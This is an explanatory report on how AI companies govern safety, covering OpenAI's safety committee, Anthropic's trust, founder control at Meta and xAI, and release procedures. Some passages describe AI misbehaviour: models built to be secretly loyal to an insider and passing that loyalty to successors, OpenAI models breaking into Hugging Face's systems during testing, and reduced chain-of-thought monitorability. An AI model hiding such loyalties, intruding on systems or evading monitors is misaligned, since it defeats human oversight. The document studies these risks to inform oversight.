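# Board Safety Committees and Multi-Stakeholder Oversight Bodies at AI Companies

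## How AI companies are governed and where safety bodies fit

A safety body at an AI company is a committee, trust or council that oversees the safety of the systems the company develops. Its members may be directors, staff or outsiders. A multi-stakeholder body draws its members from several affected groups or fields, not only from owners and managers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a committee of directors that can halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Neither body has the legal standing of a regulator. A safety body's powers come from company law, the company's charter or an agreement, so understanding them starts with the ordinary rules about who decides what in a company.

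### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders elect and can remove the directors, who together form the board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the managers and runs the business from day to day. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it described this structure and said it pushes boards towards shareholders' financial interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Customers and suppliers can bargain over terms, but a stranger harmed by someone's misuse of a model has no contract with the developer and no vote. Anthropic argued for changing the usual arrangement because AI may cause very great harm to people in that position before the law adapts.

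Boards delegate much of their work to committees of their own members, such as those for audit, pay or the nomination of new directors. A committee has whatever powers the full board gives it. Some committees study a matter and make recommendations, while others can decide on the board's behalf, and it is rarely clear from a committee's title which kind it is.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, this includes a duty to set up a system for reporting central risks to the board and to act on its warnings. An independent director is not an executive and has no tie to the company likely to sway their decisions. Stock exchanges rely heavily on independent directors but allow exceptions. Nasdaq, the exchange Anthropic chose for its listing in November 2026, normally expects an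 independent committee to nominate directors, but exempts a "controlled company". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over its board, and that it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

A company can issue several classes of shares with different numbers of votes, including none. Founders who keep the shares with many votes can sell most of the company and still win shareholder votes, an arrangement called founder control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes an unusually pure case. Class A shares, which are sold to the public, carry one vote each, and Class N shares, mostly for business partners, carry none. The seven co-founders hold a single Class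 F share through a company they own. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.

A company can change its legal purpose as well as its voting arrangements. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both PBCs. The form gives directors legal cover to hold back a lucrative model for safety reasons, but it gives the public little recourse if they release it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that PBC status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

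Nonprofit control goes further, because a nonprofit has no shareholders and its directors serve its charitable purpose. A nonprofit with the right to appoint a company's directors fills the role that a majority shareholder would otherwise fill. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns only 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, the business behind ChatGPT. Yet it can appoint and remove all of that company's directors, according to a memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025, as reported in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that follows the restructuring, says the Foundation's right to appoint directors is exclusive but its right to remove them is not. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep.

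### Four kinds of safety body

Committees of executives or senior staff are the safety bodies closest to the work. They advise management, which creates them and can merge or abolish them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards; according to Stokel-Walker, chief executive Sam Altman or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough. Anthropic relies on a single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides jointly with the chief executive. People in these posts usually know more about the model than any director, but they report, directly or through one other manager, to the person they might have to oppose.

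Directors create their board's committees and can ordinarily dissolve them by a vote. A committee may advise or decide, and its role can change. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in 2024 by making recommendations to the full board. Within months it became an oversight committee with authority, alongside the full board, to delay a release, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman stepped down from the committee that year, which Fortune (2025) described as giving it more independence. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and its power to halt a release is also written into the California memorandum, so the directors can no longer withdraw that power as freely as a board usually could. KSL reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the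 drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

An outside trust or nonprofit that chooses a company's directors sits above the board, but on other matters it only advises. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) by amending its charter to issue a special class of shares that only the trust may hold. OpenAI's nonprofit existed before its for-profit business; OpenAI dates the nonprofit to 2015 and the business to 2019. As a subsidiary, the business has no power to abolish the nonprofit.

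Anthropic's trust is more exposed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a failsafe that the three helped draft as the company's outside lawyers. It lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required share of votes rises over time. In June 2026, some months before the company listed, Fortune (2026) was still reporting that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

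Outside councils have the weakest legal position. A company sets one up by announcement or contract, usually picks the first members and pays the costs, and can let the arrangement lapse. Most councils only advise. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known exception, because Meta has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts. That promise covers content on Facebook and Instagram and gives the board no authority over the release of AI models.

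### One release decision, followed through

Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and its testers find that the model would significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch a similar model. This case is close to one of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its strongest models and for the safeguards required at each level of danger. A company whose model crosses this threshold can still release it with protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests. People inside the company are then likely to argue about whether the filters are good enough.

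Staff see the evidence first and can ask for more tests, recommend stronger filters or advise against release. At OpenAI, that advice goes to the chief executive or the alternate. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, collect criticism of it from colleagues, and send both to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decisions on the assessment and any deployment that follows. The board and the trust receive the report after those two approve it. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so a launch under this procedure does not ordinarily have to wait for the board.

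There is one exception, which might apply to the imagined case. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", meaning that the model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people whose authority the exception limits would be the first to decide whether it applies. These rules are from version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2.

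A board committee can intervene next if someone tells it in time. OpenAI's leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee could hold this model back even if it met the company's own thresholds. Anthropic's release procedure mentions the full board and the trust but assigns no step to the two-member safety and risk committee. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for leaving such decisions to the board. A board does not strictly need such a mandate, because it can order a chief executive to wait and replace one who refuses. But it has to know about the model, meet, and find a majority willing to confront the chief executive over one product.

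Outside the marginal-risk case, Anthropic's trustees could not hold the model back themselves. They could press the directors or request an external review of the risk report, which the company has committed to carry out. As a last resort, they could replace the directors they elect, and the new board could order the model's withdrawal, though probably some time after the launch. A late order could still shut off a model offered only through the company's own servers, but the company could not recall the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it had published them. Anthropic never expected the trust to step into day-to-day decisions. Its theory was that directors who answer to the trustees would weigh the danger before anyone had to step in.

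An outside council would give an opinion if the company asked for one. If not, its members would learn of the model when everyone else did, and could then object publicly or resign.

### Five questions to ask of a safety body

In this example, the four kinds of body differ in five ways, and each difference can be framed as a question about any of them.

OpenAI's committee has written authority to stop the release of any model. Anthropic's board and trust must be given a say only when the case for release rests on marginal risk. The staff groups and councils described above can only advise.

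A safety committee may not know enough to check management's judgment if it depends on management's briefings about the model. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to request whatever information their purpose reasonably requires, but Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees now choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Overseers appointed by the people they review may still act independently, but their independence then depends on their character.

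A safety body's veto works only as long as the chief executive chooses to respect it, unless the body or someone else who can enforce the veto has the power to remove the executive. Even with that power, the outcome is uncertain. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Safety bodies also differ in who can enforce their mandate if the company ignores them or they stop doing their job. Morley and colleagues write that the agreement behind Anthropic's trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no such right for the public. OpenAI made its commitments to a state attorney general, who is a public official rather than a shareholder.

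### Who holds final control

Final control is hardest to determine at Anthropic. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share decides the other three. However, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one designated seat among its four and put the matter to a vote of employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who read the filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. The numbers support his conclusion, since three directors elected by the founders and one preferred by the employees would make a majority of seven, but the committee, the founders and the employees would all have to agree.

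For the other companies in the table, the safety arrangements are as of 2025. The voting power behind committees usually changes much more slowly than the committees themselves, which a board or chief executive can reorganize very quickly.

| Company | Top safety body | Who holds final control | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board; can halt a release | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors | November 2026 |
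| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust; below it, the board's safety and risk committee | The trust, through four of seven directors, with the check by founders and employees on one of the four | November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils of executives and staff; advise | Alphabet, its parent, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Board committee on environmental, social and public policy; oversees AI policy | Shareholders, with one vote per share and no controlling holder | 2025 |
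| Meta | Senior executives, under the company's frontier safety framework | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | 2025 |
| xAI | Management, under the company's risk framework | Elon Musk, through SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 | Safety body 2025; control February 2026 |

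## Arguments for and against one person controlling an AI company

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, each run their company and can win an ordinary shareholder vote alone. Some objections to this would apply to any founder, since anyone can misjudge a model, give in to a threat or want more power than is good for other people. Defenders of founder control answer that someone has to decide, and that a founder can turn down investors' money if they cannot dismiss him.

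### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's votes on April 1, 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He holds only about 13.5% of the shares, but he has almost all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The Class A shares sold to the public carry one vote each.

As a controlled company, Meta is not required to have a majority of independent directors, but it counts eleven of its twelve directors as independent. Those eleven choose a lead director, Robert Kimmitt, who can call board meetings without Zuckerberg's agreement.

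None of the three standing committees on Meta's board is devoted to AI safety. The audit and privacy committee comes closest, because it oversees generative AI and whether products comply with the law and other requirements. It also oversees the accounts, tax, cybersecurity and the wellbeing of young users. In June 2025 the board created a risk and strategy committee, which advises it on balancing growth against risk and met twice that year. Meta does not list holding back a model among the responsibilities of either committee.

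The directors could legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, since Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion. But every director stands for election each year, and he could replace them all at the next annual meeting. Other shareholders have little influence. In 2026 NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan proposed that Meta phase in one vote per share. The board opposed the proposal, which won 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Zuckerberg presumably voted against it, in which case at least two thirds of the other votes cast were in favor.

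Musk's position is even stronger. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that he had 85.1% of the votes before the sale. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share afterwards at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks managing the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Musk has most of the company's ten-vote Class B shares, whose holders elect a majority of the board. He can also elect the remaining directors as long as he keeps most of the combined vote.

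SpaceX said it would use the exemptions available to controlled companies, some of which Meta has chosen not to use. SpaceX's directors before the sale included its finance chief and several venture capitalists, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Any committee that SpaceX's board created to oversee xAI's managers on safety would answer to directors whom Musk can replace.

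Those directors also could not dismiss Musk. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Pension fund overseers complained in a letter that he could therefore lose his job only by voting against himself.

### One person's mistakes

If a controlling founder misjudges a model, the mistake stands until he changes his mind. Employees may point out the problem, but they cannot overrule him. Giving other people a vote helps if they sometimes notice what he misses.

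Suppose that each member of a committee recognizes a dangerous release with probability 0.7 and wrongly objects to a safe one with probability 0.1, and that members make their mistakes independently. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Who decides | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| Three people, any of whom can veto | 97.3% | 27.1% |
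| Three people who all rely on the same briefing, under either rule | 70% | 10% |

A majority stops a dangerous release if all three members recognize the danger (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441), a total chance of 78.4%. The veto rule fails only when all three miss the danger, which has a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). The same method gives the figures for safe releases.

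On these numbers, a majority of three is better than one person in both respects. The choice between a majority and a veto is harder and depends on how common dangerous releases are. If one release in twenty is dangerous, then over a thousand releases the veto rule stops about nine more dangerous ones than the majority rule, but it also blocks about 231 more safe ones, or roughly 24 for each extra dangerous release stopped. That tradeoff might be justified if a single mistake could start an epidemic, but it would be absurd if the company could withdraw a faulty model the next day.

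All of the gain comes from the members making different mistakes. If all three know only what one briefing tells them and draw the same conclusion from it, they catch 70% of dangerous releases and block 10% of safe ones, exactly as one person would. Real committees fall between this case and full independence. If the members think alike in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, a majority catches 74.2% of dangerous releases, which preserves about half of the original improvement. A founder who adds two directors and has his own staff brief them may therefore gain very little, even if both directors are capable and honest.

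### Pressure and temptation

If one person controls an AI company, outsiders can influence its decisions by threatening or bribing that person alone, even if that person has good judgment. A government that wants a model for a weapon, or a blackmailer who wants a copy of it, would have to win over two members of a three-person board that decides by majority vote. A board offers less protection against pressure that affects every director at once, such as a falling share price. And if any member can veto a release, a rival who wants to obstruct the company needs to win over only one of them.

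Temptation is harder to guard against, because the person may not notice it in himself. OpenAI's founders argued about this risk in 2017, when the company was two years old.

OpenAI's founders were concerned from the start about who would control advanced AI. In the May 2015 email that opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. By 2016 Musk was worried that Google's DeepMind might bring about an AI dictatorship, according to Tom's Hardware.

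The following year the founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and agreed to set up a for-profit company. Musk then demanded a majority of the equity, absolute control and the chief executive post, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published while he was suing the company.

On September 20, 2017, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He called the talks the highest-stakes conversation he and Brockman had ever taken part in, according to the opening of the email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning to Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was their term for the better-than-human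 AI they hoped to build. Musk had told them that he did not want to control it, but they replied that his behavior in the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him.

Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", as quoted in Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*. In the same email, they raised doubts about Altman too, asking him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reported. OpenAI rejected Musk's terms.

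OpenAI had an interest in making Musk look bad when it published its timeline, and in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining over their own share of control. But their objection was to a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he ever chose to, and it would apply equally to someone they trusted.

Musk later endorsed a version of the principle. In early 2024 he said he would not be comfortable making Tesla, his car company, a leader in AI unless he had about 25% of the votes. He described this as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). He holds more than three times that share of the votes at SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

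### When power no longer needs many helpers

A founder who controls an ordinary company still depends on thousands of people who can refuse to do something outrageous. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken this check, and that the consequences could affect whole countries.

One argument against one person controlling an AI company is that AI could help that person seize a country. Soldiers have to carry out a coup or at least stand aside, and afterwards officials, police and workers have to keep the state running. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or go on strike, so a would-be dictator needs broad cooperation. If AI systems can do these people's work, he may not need their cooperation.

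A head of state could carry out such a coup openly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him, even when his orders are illegal. Alternatively, someone inside a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to themselves while it appeared to serve its users normally. Developers use AI to help build later models, so the model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually deploy one without knowing about this loyalty. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people at a leading developer could keep exclusive access to its best systems and use them to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons. They would have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff, with no one who might object.

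The head of an AI company is unusually well placed for the second and third of these. He may be able to influence how staff train a model and decide who can use it before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, and check them for secret loyalties. They also want several independent groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities.

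This argument supports a different kind of oversight from that in the voting example. A committee that only approves releases would have nothing to vote on if the danger came from a model the company did not release. A model with a secret loyalty might also pass every test for dangerous biological knowledge. Overseers would need to know who inside the company is using the strongest models and who can change their training. A larger board does not solve the problem, because seven directors loyal to one another are still a small group. On this point, the argument supports choosing overseers from outside the company, with separate loyalties and careers that do not depend on the founder.

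How seriously to take the risk that one person could use an AI company's systems to stage a coup depends on two uncertain assumptions. The systems would have to be good enough to replace most of the people a coup needs, and much better than the systems available to those who might resist. A coup would be much harder if several companies and governments had similar AI. But citizens might never be able to undo a successful coup, so even a small probability of one is a reason not to rely entirely on one person's restraint.

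### The case for leaving one person in charge

Committees are slow because members have to find a time to meet, read the evidence and argue about it. Meta's full board met only eight times in 2025. If attackers start using a newly released model to break into hospitals, the company may have only hours to act. A founder in full control can shut the model down without persuading anyone.

The rules for stopping and starting can differ, however. A company can let any one of several people pause a model at once and require them all to agree before it goes ahead. Delay then costs the company sales but does not leave the public exposed to an unsafe model. Still, the veto rule in the illustration blocked more than a quarter of safe releases, and a company with that many false alarms would probably abolish the committee or learn to work around it.

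Sharing a decision can also blur responsibility for it. Each board member may assume that another has checked the evidence, and after a disaster each can point to the vote. A founder who decides alone has nobody else to blame. But knowing who is responsible is of limited use if nobody can act on it. Everyone knows that Elon Musk is in charge at SpaceX, but that does not help other shareholders remove him. A board can keep responsibility clear without giving one person control, either by recording each member's vote and reasons or by requiring the chief executive to propose and sign for every release while a committee has the power to refuse.

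The objection about expertise is more serious. The members of Meta's risk and strategy committee are a technology investor, a venture capitalist, a philanthropist who used to run an energy investment fund and the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship. They may give excellent advice on strategy, but none of them is obviously qualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus more contagious.

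Members like these can do harm under majority rule. Suppose the person in the illustration who recognizes 70% of dangerous releases sits with two colleagues who each recognize 40%. A majority of the three stops only 49.6%, fewer than the expert would stop alone, because the two weaker members can outvote the expert. If any member can veto, the same three people stop 89.2%, since nobody can overrule the expert's objection, though they would also raise more false alarms.

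A chief executive who founded the company will often understand it and its technology better than any outsider, but he is not an expert in everything. Zuckerberg presumably learns about biological risks from specialists on his staff, much as a director would. Directors can learn as much as he does about such questions if they can hire their own specialists and have enough time to question management's.

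The strongest argument for founder control is financial. Holding back a finished model could cost a company months of revenue, and shareholders who dislike the decision can vote out the directors or sell the company to someone less cautious, unless a founder with most of the votes opposes them. Meta's board defends its shares with unequal voting rights partly on these grounds, arguing that they let directors and managers focus on the long term. A board without such a founder may have legal control but be unable to use it. For example, OpenAI's directors used their authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

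Investors do not seem to have suffered much from giving founders this freedom. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, of technology companies that have listed in the US since 1980 with similar stocks. Companies with unequal voting shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks over their first three years, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. The comparison does not establish that founder control caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on extra votes. Share prices also do not include the harm a company's products do to third parties, unless the company eventually has to pay for it.

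The main weakness of relying on a committed founder is that his votes protect him whatever he decides. NorthStar's proposal mentioned that Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025, when investors were alarmed by its AI spending. Although the investors were worried about their returns rather than safety, they wanted Meta to slow down, and Zuckerberg had enough votes to refuse.

Outsiders also have no reliable way to tell a founder who cares about safety from one who only claims to because it is good for business. Even a sincere founder may change his mind when a rival gets ahead. Zuckerberg is in his early forties and could control Meta for decades, so people who trust him today are also trusting his future judgment about systems that do not exist yet.

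A company can protect itself from investors without giving one person final control. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust, each run by several people, can choose most or all of a company's directors. Even Anthropic's founder share belongs to seven co-founders jointly. These arrangements provide some of the independence from investors that founder control offers, and they allow someone to say no. But the people involved must be willing to do so when the chief executive, the staff and the investors all want to go ahead.

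## The power to delay a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the broadest written power over releases of any safety body described so far, and its chair has testified that the committee has used it. The committee started in 2024 with only an advisory role.

### From advice to authority

OpenAI's board announced the committee on May 28, 2024, the same month co-founder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike left. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products".

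According to OpenAI (2024), the committee's first members were four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine worked for the company, including Altman, who as chief executive was in charge of the other five. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, some of which its own members ran, and make recommendations to the full board.

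Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August, when Altman still had a seat, according to OpenAI's announcement.

In September the committee gained the power to delay a launch, and Altman and the employees left it. Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. OpenAI also made these four directors responsible for approving a new framework for deciding when a model is ready. They had already reviewed the safety tests for o1, a reasoning model, but OpenAI reported no changes as a result.

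The committee's powers came from a board resolution dated September 15, 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that might have made the resolution irrelevant. According to Not For Private Gain, the business would have become a typical public benefit corporation, and a separate nonprofit would have done philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the restructuring because both supervise charities like OpenAI's nonprofit. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" from the two offices. The nonprofit stayed in control and kept the committee.

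### What the 2025 agreements require

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after accepting similar conditions from both states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out in the most detail.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, not to the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, up to halting a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow.

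If the committee can only halt a release, the launch goes ahead when the committee does nothing, whereas an approval right, in its ordinary meaning, makes the launch wait until the committee agrees. This difference could decide whether a launch planned for Monday goes ahead if management briefs the members on the Friday before. The contract presumably settles which power the committee has, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026.

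On safety and security issues, the memorandum also requires directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If delaying a model would cost $500 million and the danger were uncertain, they could not weigh the loss to shareholders against the danger, as directors of an ordinary PBC could.

This rule is harder to apply than it looks because arguments about the mission can favor the same decision as the shareholders' interest. A director could argue that the $500 million would pay for safety research, or that a delay would help a less careful rival. The rule applies to directors and committee members, with no mention of the managers who run the tests and set the schedule.

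The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. He cannot vote at those meetings, so any power he has over a launch comes through the committee.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*). But they made those powers harder to take away, because the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. The attorney general cannot veto a change under this requirement, but advance notice gives time to go to court.

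Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, called the nonprofit's oversight of the company unusual. He said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

### How a release reaches the committee

A release begins with tests under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main frontier safety framework. The tests are meant to show whether a model has reached dangerous levels of ability in areas such as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. If a model reaches the highest level, called critical, the framework commits OpenAI to stop developing it further. OpenAI also commits to working with outside testers. In November 2026 it began giving four organizations continuing access to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, as described in *Our first phase of embedded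 assessments*.

The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the framework makes the group responsible for determining how someone might use the model to cause harm, whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Altman or his alternate then decides on management's behalf.

The committee's role is less well documented. OpenAI has promised to brief it on major releases. In testimony in May 2026, Kolter mentioned a "final review" by the committee and said members sometimes asked for more data beforehand. This suggests that the committee reviews a release near the end, probably after management has decided to go ahead. It is unclear who decides which releases are major. If management does, it may be able to launch a model it considers minor without briefing the committee.

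The Preparedness Framework is of limited help here because OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring. As of September 2026, it did not mention that the committee belonged to the nonprofit or that the committee could require safeguards and halt a deployment.

A release is also a late point at which to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use inside the company and use by the public. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them, so stopping a release could not have prevented the break-in. The committee's authority covers "model development and deployment", so it should be able to intervene earlier, but OpenAI has not explained which decisions before release need the committee's approval.

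### The delays so far

For its first year and a half, the committee gave outsiders little evidence that it had stopped anything. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether the committee had halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Around the same time, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

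Kolter testified about the committee's role in delaying releases on May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times a release had slipped because members asked for information before the final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

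Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. He was under oath, but OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, and showing that its nonprofit was active helped the company. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A delay could mean a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for better safeguards.

The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. A director can ask for another test without accusing anyone of recklessness or winning a vote, and management has a good reason to comply if the final review cannot finish without an answer. A count of formal delays would miss this influence. The lack of pushback shows that OpenAI accepted the requests it received, but a company willing to wait a few days for the committee might still resist waiting six months.

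In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, violated a California law that requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI disputed the claim. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch. The committee was well placed to insist on this because it can delay a release, but there is no public account of what it did.

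### The release of Astra

OpenAI released a model called Astra in September 2026. By August 18, it had determined that Astra models might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for that level, because OpenAI had planned to write them later, before any model reached it.

OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra within about a week and a half. Its precautions included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Before the launch, Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that it should have written down beforehand.

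The chain-of-thought monitorability of Astra-class models had also dropped, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. This means that people and other software were less able to detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The paper says that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had worked on finding out what caused the drop.

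The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, the committee must have approved Astra's launch or chosen not to stop it. The report does not describe a vote or any conditions. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

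The framework had no standard for a critical model, so the committee had to judge for itself whether Astra's new protections were good enough. The committee's power to halt a model even when the thresholds allow its release is most useful in this situation. The members may have studied the evidence closely and made a reasonable decision, but outsiders cannot tell whether they approved the model carefully or in a hurry.

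### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026, shortly after Astra's release. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests.

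In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and described these as subjective estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary.

He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can use that standard to judge very little about the committee he joined, because it keeps its proceedings confidential.

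Christiano had worked on testing AI models for the US government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation says he is still a senior technical adviser there but will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported instead that he had left CAISI and was advising another safety office in the department. It also reported suspicions that AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation.

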